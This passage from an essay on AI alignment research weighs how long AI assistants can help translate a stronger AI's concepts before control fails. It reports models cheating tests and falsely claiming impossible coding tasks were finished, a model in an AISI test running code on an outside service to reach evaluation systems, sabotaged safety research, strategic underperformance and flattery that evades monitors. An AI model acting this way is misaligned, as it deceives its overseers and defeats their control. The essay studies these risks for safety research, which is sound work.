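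The argument is much weaker when the AI's job is concept translation. Cutting off internet access limits what an AI can do directly, but it can also do harm through its explanations. A reviewer who cannot follow an explanation has trouble distinguishing sabotage from a difficult but correct step, so much of control is lost when the explanations stop being legible. Control could therefore hold up to 80 for an AI that writes code with a formal proof, but fail soon after 40 for one that explains concepts.

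AI concepts may also stay understandable to people for longer than the argument assumes. Language models learned most of their concepts from people, and better tools have made even old models easier to interpret. Nobody has shown that a general AI's concepts ever become unteachable, or at what level of capability they would. This ordering of the windows rests more on a plausible account of what understanding requires than on direct evidence.

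### If control ends first

An AI does not need alien concepts to defeat its safeguards. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem itself to make sure the stronger AIs it built shared its goals. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably have a better chance of taking control than of doing alignment research.

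People could have understood how Stalin gained power without a new ontology, but understanding it would not have been enough to stop him. AIs that gained power in a similar way could defeat control while people could still follow every concept they used, so the control window could close before the concept-translation window.

The commenter added that an AI doing alignment research for people would face burdens that an AI trying to take over would not. Carlsmith replied that a rogue AI would have the advantage of escaping any handicaps people had imposed, but would still have to work to preserve its goals if it made itself more capable. He granted that there may be a range in which AI can take over but cannot yet do top-level alignment research, though he doesn't treat it as the central case.

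This disagreement bears on whether the control window exists for alignment research. If Carlsmith is right, AI will match top researchers no later than it becomes able to take over, and there may be a useful gap between the two. If the commenter is right, control can fail before AI is any good at the research. Evidence from 2026 gives the commenter some support. Fable 5 did worse than human researchers at judging safety proposals, while an OpenAI model was already able to break into Hugging Face. But breaking into one company is very far from taking control of the world, and AI does not need to match top experts to help them.

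Some people who favour keeping humans in charge also expect control to fail soon unless something changes. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan, in which aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones and help people keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. In the terms used here, control's closing edge would keep rising ahead of the misaligned AIs. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks the current path leads quickly to a loss of control. The plan would require capping the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that.

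The incidents and sandbox tests of 2026 are weaker evidence about which window closes first than they may seem, because they mostly show where weak or careless control fails. A careful developer could potentially control much more capable AIs. If the control window does close first, extending it directly lengthens the overlap, until the limit becomes legibility, which closes the translation window.

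### If both end together

Written reasoning helps keep both windows open, because monitors and human readers depend on it. If developers switched to latent reasoning, which isn't written out, the capability level at which each window closes could drop suddenly, even if models became no more capable.

If the switch lowered the end of legibility from 40 to 25 and the end of control from 80 to 35, the overlap would fall from six months to about four. It would also end before hard concepts appeared at 30, so researchers would lose all the time they had to study them.

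A change in how developers build AI could have a similar effect. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that current training methods may never make AI good at conceptual work. The first AI that is good at it might then be quite different from today's language models, and many other expectations about AI would be wrong too. Nearly everything known about when either window closes comes from language models, so people would have little idea of the new closing times.

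Losing readable reasoning would probably lower the capability level at which each window closes, but by different amounts, and one would still close first. Concept translation could continue because the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero even though it never wrote out any reasoning. Control could also continue because developers would still have access limits and monitors that watch actions.

Because both windows depend on readable reasoning, the edges of the two windows cannot be treated as independent. A single design decision might weaken both legibility and control, so a developer cannot assume that strong control will make up for a loss of legibility. This also makes keeping a model's reasoning readable unusually valuable, because it can lengthen the overlap whichever window closes first.

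### If the windows never meet

In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, Rogero (2025) argues that any AI capable enough to solve alignment could also successfully rebel. The post responds to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research about well-aligned AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields. Rogero thinks this much ability, together with the speed and number of modern AI systems, might be enough to take over the world.

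Rogero also expects such an AI to work out its own motives. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities that the AI has to resolve. It cannot ask a person about every trade-off, because there are so many that it would never get anything done. An AI capable of doing the research would therefore also be able to question why it should do it.

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris replied that control is meant to get useful work even out of an AI that knows it is misaligned. Rogero answered that an AI smart enough to solve alignment could probably also escape control, but left the detailed argument for later.

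Greenblatt accepts much of this. He agrees that AIs as capable as those in his thought experiment would pose a serious threat and would be at least challenging to control while doing productive work. He doesn't claim that AIs too weak to rebel could fully automate safety research. If people deferred to an AI on all of that research, he says, the AI could almost by definition take over. But he thinks people may be able to get a good deal of helpful labour from AI while keeping it under control, without deferring to it fully.

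Greenblatt wants to use that labour to align AIs that are only just capable enough to take over the research, so that people can safely defer to them. Those AIs must reliably pursue their developers' aims when managing the research, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. They need not share every human value, and he thinks aligning them may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. He also thinks it reasonably likely that AIs at this level would not scheme, even without a major advance in alignment.

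In the threshold model, much of the disagreement is about the capability level at which the window opens. Suppose control fails at a capability of 80, solving alignment outright takes 100, and helping people with parts of the problem takes only 10. Then there is no window for solving alignment outright, as Rogero says, but there is a wide one for partial help, as Greenblatt says. Both can be right, and the remaining question is how much the partial help is worth. Rogero doubts that partial progress on alignment makes powerful AI much safer.

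Simon Lermen, in a comment on the same post, compares alignment to an excavation. Enough human-level AI labour will finish the job if the ground is all sand, but it will only clear the surface if there is bedrock underneath. Lermen thinks bedrock is more likely because he expects alignment to need breakthroughs of genius, and he says this would shrink the sweet spot, if there is one. He also suggests that a language model may be unable to fully interpret another of similar capability, just as one person cannot fully understand another's thoughts.

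Proposing thousands of candidate translations and building cases that distinguish between them takes a lot of labour but doesn't obviously take genius, so this part of concept translation probably has a window. Establishing that a translation will stay correct in situations nobody can check may require a new idea, so this part may not have one.

The concept-translation window could also be empty without any rebellion, if an AI's concepts became unlearnable at 40 but assistants became useful for explaining concepts only at 45. One comment on Carlsmith's essay suggests that research that makes AI stronger may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because people can check progress in capabilities against fairly objective measures, ultimately including revenue, but must judge progress in alignment themselves and may be wrong. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible. If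 it is true, AI could be accelerating its own development while it was still a poor assistant for concept translation.

### How fast capability is moving

The three-month doubling time in the example is close to a recent measurement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

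The main measure was how much experimental computing time a model needed to reach a given score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

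The final scores show a much slower trend. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared how good each model's best result was, ignoring how quickly it got there. On that measure, performance relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Putting their doubling times into the example gives very different overlaps:

| Doubling time | Whole overlap (10 to 40) | Time with hard concepts (30 to 40) |
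|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (low end for the multiplier) | 3.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 3.0 months (central estimate) | 6.0 months | 1.2 months |
| 5.0 months (high end) | 10.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 14.6 months (final scores) | 29.2 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of measure matters more than the statistical uncertainty in the three-month estimate. Neither measure captures how alien a model's concepts are or how well it could evade a monitor. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that, unlike concept translation, were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. Their results are therefore better evidence about how soon AI will speed up its own development than about how soon it will help people understand AI.

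Assuming a constant doubling time may overstate the time available. If the first doubling took three months and the second took half as long, the overlap would last four and a half months, with about 19 days left for the hard concepts. There are signs of acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

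Several people shortened their forecasts after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Ajeya Cotra, another co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge* and now a researcher at METR, said in an interview recorded in October 2025 that there might be a year or less between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. This is close to Redwood's estimate, and the example's nine-month control window is consistent with both. These estimates are expert judgements about an event that has never happened. They also concern control, so they limit how long the overlap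 could last but don't show whether legibility would end sooner.

A year-long window would not guarantee a year's worth of safety work. Cotra points out that AI companies plan to redirect AI labour to safety when the time comes, but none has committed to a specific share, and competition would be most intense at that point. A participant in a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, agrees that slow progress would give control a better chance, but is pessimistic about making the necessary scientific breakthroughs in the time available.

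### What deliberate delay adds

Developers can lengthen both windows by slowing down. If capability doubled every six months instead of every three, the overlap in the example would last a year, and there would be two and a half months with the hard concepts. This works in any ordering, provided the windows overlap to begin with.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares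 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered such doubts by citing other sacrifices in Amodei's essay, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

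Even if the delay is entirely genuine, it may add very little time, because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

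The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a much stronger new model to improve later models. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

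The longer waiting period delays the later milestone more than the earlier one, so it would lengthen the time between them by very roughly one and a half to three months. The extra time could be useful for concept translation if hard concepts first appear at about this stage. The rule would also let safety researchers study each new model before it helped build its successor.

The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. In the example, stopping all progress for six weeks at 35 would more than double the time available for hard concepts, from 1.25 months to about 2.6. The same pause at 20 would give researchers six more weeks with concepts that were still easy to translate. Nobody knows where current models are on this scale, so a developer could easily pause too early, but waiting for clear signs of alien concepts would risk pausing too late.

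Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much delay is necessary. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

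## Whether people can check an assistant's conceptual work

A slower pace would give researchers more time with an AI assistant, but the time is of little use if they cannot tell its good work from its bad. Suppose an assistant with no hidden objective gives its developers a map connecting a more capable AI's concepts to human ones. The map may still be wrong, because the assistant may have misunderstood the more capable AI or learned in training to write whatever reviewers approve of.

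### How people find out whether research is any good

In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a score, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text, and people only have to check whether the score went up. Some alignment work is like this, including the experiment in which Chen and colleagues' agents reduced known faults in small models.

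Ordinary science is harder to evaluate. A biologist has to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and no single number is enough to decide either question. But further experiments can settle many disagreements, and people are fairly good at checking any mathematics involved. Carlsmith thinks that people have a strong record of judging this kind of work, and that a lot of alignment research is work of this kind.

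He calls the remaining kind conceptual research, which is research that experiments and formal proofs can do little to check. People think and argue about it but never get to see the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. He sees parts of alignment research as similar, including making important concepts precise, describing threats that nobody can test for yet, and putting together the overall case that a system is safe.

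Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not how much original thought it takes. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can also stop being conceptual once experiments become possible. People were writing about deceptive AI long before any model was capable enough for experiments on it.

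Someone who cannot evaluate work directly can still ask where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A physicist can read it and look for mistakes, while anybody else can find out who wrote it and whether other physicists respect them. People usually do some of both. They often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so they have to examine its work more closely to be equally confident.

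AI can help people check this work, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by arguing both sides. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough when the people checking know far less than the work requires. A large team of average crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and AIs debated the important points. Experts would be much better able to evaluate the work of an AI about as good as they are.

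### Automating the testable work first

Carlsmith hopes that AI will first automate the alignment research that people can test, and that a great deal of this research will then improve how people check the rest. AI researchers could run many experiments on whether debate helps people find errors, or on how a model trained on easy problems behaves on hard ones. They could also study models' internals for signs that a model is really trying to do the task.

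Some of these experiments could use philosophical material. Carlsmith has suggested planting errors in philosophical arguments to see whether a checking method catches them, and having AIs forecast what will happen in a simulated civilisation before running the simulation to check. Both would give researchers an answer to compare with, which they normally lack in these subjects. They would still have to judge whether a method that catches planted errors also catches the ones philosophers make by accident.

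He is cautiously optimistic that testable research will be enough to produce AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, but he assumes that superintelligence will also require conceptual advances. Even the case for trusting the first expert-level AI would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to judge what many different experiments show when taken together.

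### Which parts of a concept map people can test

An assistant that has studied a stronger AI might report that a certain pattern in the AI's activations is that AI's concept of deceiving someone. Researchers can test much of this. They can check whether the pattern appears when the AI tells a lie that they have set up in advance, and whether removing the pattern stops the lying. Munigety's experiment with GPT-2 shows why the second test is needed, since removing fifteen clearly labelled features made almost no difference.

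Formal methods also help people check the assistant's work. If the assistant supplies a matrix that converts the AI's features into human ones, as in Lang and Forré's theory, a computer can check the conversion on every recorded case. Mathematicians can prove what would follow if the conversion held in all cases.

Neither method shows whether the pattern matches what people mean by deception. Someone might let a friend keep a comforting false belief, bluff at poker, or write a true sentence knowing that the reader will misunderstand it. Experiments can show which of these the AI groups together, but people have to decide which should count as deception. They may disagree about these cases, and they have no opinions yet about cases that only a much more capable AI would think of.

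The assistant's report also implies that the AI has no other way of representing deception. But the AI may have a second pattern for misleading large groups of people, which never appeared in the tests because every test involved only one person. Researchers can look for such patterns, but they cannot check every possibility.

People can test most of the work in concept translation, and AI may soon do that work very well. The part they can't test is small, but a decision to trust the stronger AI would depend on it.

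### When an assistant finds nothing missing

John Wentworth pressed Carlsmith on this in the comments on his essay. He had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two numbers. Wentworth attributed the discrepancy to a false assumption that one group of researchers had made without noticing. He argued that ordinary science is full of such errors, that finding them takes conceptual thought, and that an AI trained mainly on experimental results would not necessarily learn to find them.

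Carlsmith agreed about the kind of thinking involved. But if an AI proposed that the chemicals leave the gap between the cells before the cells reabsorb them, and that one experiment had therefore timed the wrong thing, scientists could probably test that. This makes it ordinary science in his sense.

Wentworth replied that this covers only the problems an AI points out. He would also want to ask an assistant whether an analysis lacks some important idea. He can usually verify a gap that it names, but if it says the analysis looks good, he has no way to verify that nothing is missing. He said he already has this problem with LLMs, which sometimes flatter him and fail to mention that a model he has shown them rests on a confusion.

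Planting gaps would give researchers a rough idea of how far they can trust such reassurance. Suppose half of all concept maps have a serious gap. Suppose also that an assistant finds four out of five of the gaps researchers plant and never reports one that isn't there. If it finds real gaps equally often, it will reject 40 out of 100 maps and pass 60, and 10 of those 60 will have a serious gap. A map it passes therefore has a one in six chance of being seriously incomplete. The true figure is probably higher, because researchers can only plant gaps they have thought of.

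Another participant suggested training an AI very heavily to raise useful considerations and hoping that this would cover everything well enough. Wentworth replied that "hope" was the right word, because the plan rests on an assumption that can't be verified. He added that heavy reinforcement learning already teaches models to game their rewards.

Carlsmith's main reply was that other fields face the same difficulty. Somebody who asks an AI for a more efficient neural network design cannot know whether it has offered the best one it could find. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve this problem, because they want AI that is good at biology and AI research, and both need conceptual thought. He was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than these fields, and he didn't think general pessimism about training was one. Wentworth roughly agreed with the comparison.

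The comparison is convincing for an assistant's ability to come up with ideas, but less so for safety checks. A company doesn't need to know whether it has found the best network design, because missing it only makes the model somewhat less efficient. But developers who rely on a concept map need to know that it has no serious gap. Commercial pressure will probably produce assistants that are very good at finding gaps, but it gives people little reason to work out when the search is complete.

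Carlsmith himself sees limits to the comparison. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and companies might not automate biology until AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, which would be too late to help.

Another commenter thought that experiments matter in science partly because they settle arguments. In a field like biology, a few people with good judgement often work out the answer early from indirect evidence, then collect more until everyone else has to agree. Philosophy never produces that kind of evidence against bad ideas, so their supporters can stay in charge and hire people who agree with them. If this is right, a laboratory might employ someone who could recognise a bad concept map and still have no good way of knowing whom to believe.

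### Tasks that people systematically misjudge

Bowkis and colleagues begin with a similar distinction, between crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, and fuzzy ones, which do not. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether there is a bus in a photograph, even though it is difficult to define exactly what a bus looks like. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones that people tend to misjudge in the same direction. Asking more people doesn't help with these, because their errors don't cancel out.

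Scientists have misjudged such questions before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Experiments and Einstein's special relativity eventually corrected them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar mistake, because a developer who believes an overly optimistic safety assessment may deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

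People may misjudge an assistant's work on some tasks, such as deciding what a measurement shows. Researchers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and decide how much this reveals. A concept map raises the same problem, because its success on cases people understand is only indirect evidence about the cases they don't.

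Another is combining pieces of evidence that are not independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI is not scheming, all relying on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose a safe AI would pass every study and a scheming one would pass each with a probability of one half. If the studies are independent, a scheming AI has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. Someone who initially thought scheming was 50 per cent likely should then lower that to about 0.1 per cent.

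If there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming AI would pass every study in that case, the probability that it passes all ten is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024), or slightly more than 10 per cent. The same person should then put the probability of scheming at about 9 per cent, roughly ninety times the earlier figure. All ten papers could be sound given the theory, and an eleventh of the same kind would barely change this estimate.

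Current models already produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from spring 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates are weak evidence about everyday work, but models also cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

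Impossible tasks may be common in concept translation. A stronger AI might have nothing that corresponds to honesty, and an assistant asked to find its concept of honesty would be in much the same position as a model given an unsolvable coding task. People can usually expose a false report of success on a coding task by running the program. But an assistant could present the nearest pattern in the stronger AI as its concept of honesty, and the resulting concept map might look fine on every case people thought to try.

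### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch than a human researcher's, and all five apply to concept maps.

The first is training on human approval, which doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers overlook. An assistant trained this way might learn that reviewers like maps built from familiar categories. It would then describe the stronger AI in terms that people find natural, whether or not those terms fit the AI. This is the human simulator problem again, applied to research reports instead of answers about a diamond.

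AI also makes mistakes that no person would make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could work out that it was being tested for scheming. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues. Suppose an assistant writes a thousand short stories about deception and finds a pattern in the stronger AI that responds to all of them. The pattern might be a response to the assistant's prose style, and a human reviewer would be unlikely to think of that.

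Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If ten copies of an assistant review a map and approve it, their approval may be little better evidence than one copy's. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, but those models learned from much of the same text.

The amount of work also makes checking difficult. An assistant could support one map with thousands of experiments, and hundreds of them might depend on the same early decision about what counts as a false belief. Reviewers with limited time might read only the summary, and they could easily miss that experiments that look unrelated depend on the same decision.

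Finally, people may be unable to follow the argument at all. An assistant might be able to explain one alien concept only by using several others. If people cannot learn those either, the concept-translation window has closed. The other four problems can arise while the window is still open, so people might understand every sentence of an explanation and still accept a wrong map.

These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much each one matters. One advantage of AI assistants over human colleagues is that researchers can study the assistants' mistakes in bulk. They can give an assistant the same problem a thousand times with small changes and examine its internal workings as it solves it. This might reveal an obvious pattern in mistakes that would only look strange in a single report.

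### Two remedies

One possible remedy is to train an assistant on tasks people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For instance, a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training can be no better than the honesty tests. Nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over, either, since people can't judge the new task.

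For concept translation, researchers could train an assistant on pairs of small models whose concepts they had chosen, so that they knew which concepts matched. The assistant might become excellent at matching those concepts and still fail on a model whose concepts nobody designed. A good theory of how AI generalises would help researchers predict whether it would fail, but no adequate theory exists yet.

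The other remedy, scalable oversight, is to make the judging easier. Someone who cannot evaluate a whole safety assessment might be able to evaluate one step of it, and a debate between two AIs could identify the step that matters most. Bowkis and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. Some steps still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. And existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten papers.

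The first weakness may be worse for a concept map than for most research. People could answer many small questions about whether the pattern appears when an AI bluffs, exaggerates or keeps quiet. They would then have to decide whether the cases where it appears together amount to deception, which is about as hard as the original question.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test these remedies where somebody knows the answer. Researchers could use problems that experts can judge and novices can't, then see which methods bring the novices closer to the experts. They could also use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI replace a large body of research with a few new results that carry most of the same information. A second AI would read only the new results and try to predict the original conclusions, and its success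 would measure how much of the information the new results had kept.

### A proof that people certified before they understood it

In mathematics, people can already check an AI's work without following it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

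The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Fields medalist James Maynard made the same observation in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge himself was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his account of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

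Mathematicians could trust the result without trusting Claude because a small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel also works very differently from a language model, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Mint reports that the checkers worked from an inert copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code.

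A proof checker cannot establish that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. People had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, as part of a project described in the 2025 paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. The hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function is either a negative even integer or a complex number whose real part is one half. A mathematician who knows nothing about the proof can read this short statement and see that it is what Riemann proposed.

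Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team soon compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of its original length, and found that it was correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend the next few months studying how the proof works. The theorem is already settled, so they have no deadline for this work.

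The proof took a lot of conceptual thought, some of it Claude's. Alpöge chose the general approach, which extends a 1969 argument about a simpler problem, and Claude worked out a crucial detail of the extension. The work still isn't conceptual research by Carlsmith's definition, because a computer could check the result.

People disagree about what else such an AI could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (his reaction appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could get much better at building stronger AI while people still couldn't tell whether it had translated a concept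 correctly.

### What could check a concept map

A concept map has no agreed formal statement to check it against, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does in Mathlib. Before the assistant started work, people would have to write down and agree on exactly what makes a pattern an AI's concept of honesty, and doing that would already solve much of the problem. De Blanc's criterion is precise enough for a computer to check, but it leaves out why anybody wanted the goal.

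A weaker substitute would be for people to write a long list of cases with agreed answers in advance, keep it from the assistant, and have a computer check the map against it. This check would cover only the cases on the list, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, including all those that nobody has calculated. People would also fail to include the cases that matter most.

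Researchers could also have someone study the assistant's explanation and then predict the stronger AI's behaviour, as Kim and colleagues propose. A different team would choose the situations. Researchers could check the predictions against what the AI does, regardless of the assistant's motives or how persuasive its explanation is. This would be the best available check on whether people had learned the AI's concept, though it would not show that the concept is the one they care about.

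It would help to use methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way, as with the different versions of Lean's kernel. Researchers could read the AI's activations, change them, and watch its behaviour. They could then be suspicious of any map that did well on only one of the three.

All these checks are better at showing that a map is wrong than at showing that it is right, so developers could reasonably treat a map that passes as an alarm. If the pattern for deception appears while the stronger AI is writing a report, they should investigate. They learn much less from its absence, because the map may be incomplete. Used this way, a flawed map wastes some time on false alarms but does little other harm, as long as nobody relaxes the other safeguards because the alarm hasn't gone off.

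## What control adds to concept-translation research, and what it costs

AI control provides many of the safeguards that researchers should keep in place while they use a concept map as an alarm. Control was designed for an AI that works against its developers, but an assistant's research can also go wrong when the assistant means no harm.

### Five ways the research could go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the assistant escapes or does direct damage. An assistant working on concept translation needs to examine another model, run experiments and write reports. It rarely needs the open internet and never needs to copy itself, so developers can forbid a great deal without holding back the research, and can easily recognise an attempt to break the rules. In one cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually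 ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. It was probably only trying to pass the test, but this set off a security alert regardless of its motive, and no damage followed.

A scheming assistant could instead stay within the rules and hand over a map with a deliberate mistake, such as omitting the pattern a stronger AI uses when it deceives large groups. Limiting the assistant's access doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the map itself. According to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, control researchers have mostly studied sudden catastrophes, which are technically simpler, and have only more recently turned to sabotaged research.

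Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research if they had the chance. Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company, while another model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands. The tasks included writing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself and choosing a monitor for a model's traffic. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the kind of task, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether it was helping to change itself, which might give it a motive for sabotage.

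An automated judge flagged a small share of the runs as possible sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms. This is reassuring about how these models usually behave, but a model that sabotaged research only when it was sure of getting away with it would have passed. In 26.5 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test, and this rose to 36.3 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. The figures for the Opus 4.5 preview were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. The researchers could not see GPT-5's reasoning. Developers have released much stronger models since.

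If a model sabotaged its research, people might well miss it. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors mostly failed to tell sabotaged safety research from honest work. Control therefore offers much less protection against a false concept map than against an escape.

An assistant could also do mediocre work on purpose. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, AISI reported in December 2025 that models could underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Shenoy and colleagues note that by November 2026 some models had shown signs of covert underperformance.

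A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* points out that an AI may find it harder to hold back on research that makes AI stronger, because success there is easier to measure. Concept translation has few such measures. If an assistant reports that it found no match for the concept of honesty in a stronger model, developers may be unable to tell whether it looked hard. Another commenter suggests that a scheming AI would hold back on safety research in particular. But it might prefer to sabotage research that makes AI stronger, because a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to it as to people.

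An assistant with no hidden objective might still learn which theory its users favour and flatter them by describing the stronger AI in ways that support it. A monitor could look for this in the assistant's written reasoning, but a habit learned from a faulty reward often doesn't appear there. In the experiments reported in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, monitors failed mainly by missing unwanted behaviour that a faulty reward had encouraged. Using a much stronger monitor raised two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on scales from 0 to 1. In a task with a biased judge, the models rarely discussed the bias in their reasoning, and the stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weaker one.

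One commenter on Wentworth's post proposes countering flattery by asking the same question several times, each time implying that the user holds a different opinion, and averaging the answers. A large difference between the answers would also reveal flattery. This wouldn't catch an assistant that tailors its answers to a bias all its reviewers share, because rewording the question doesn't change that bias.

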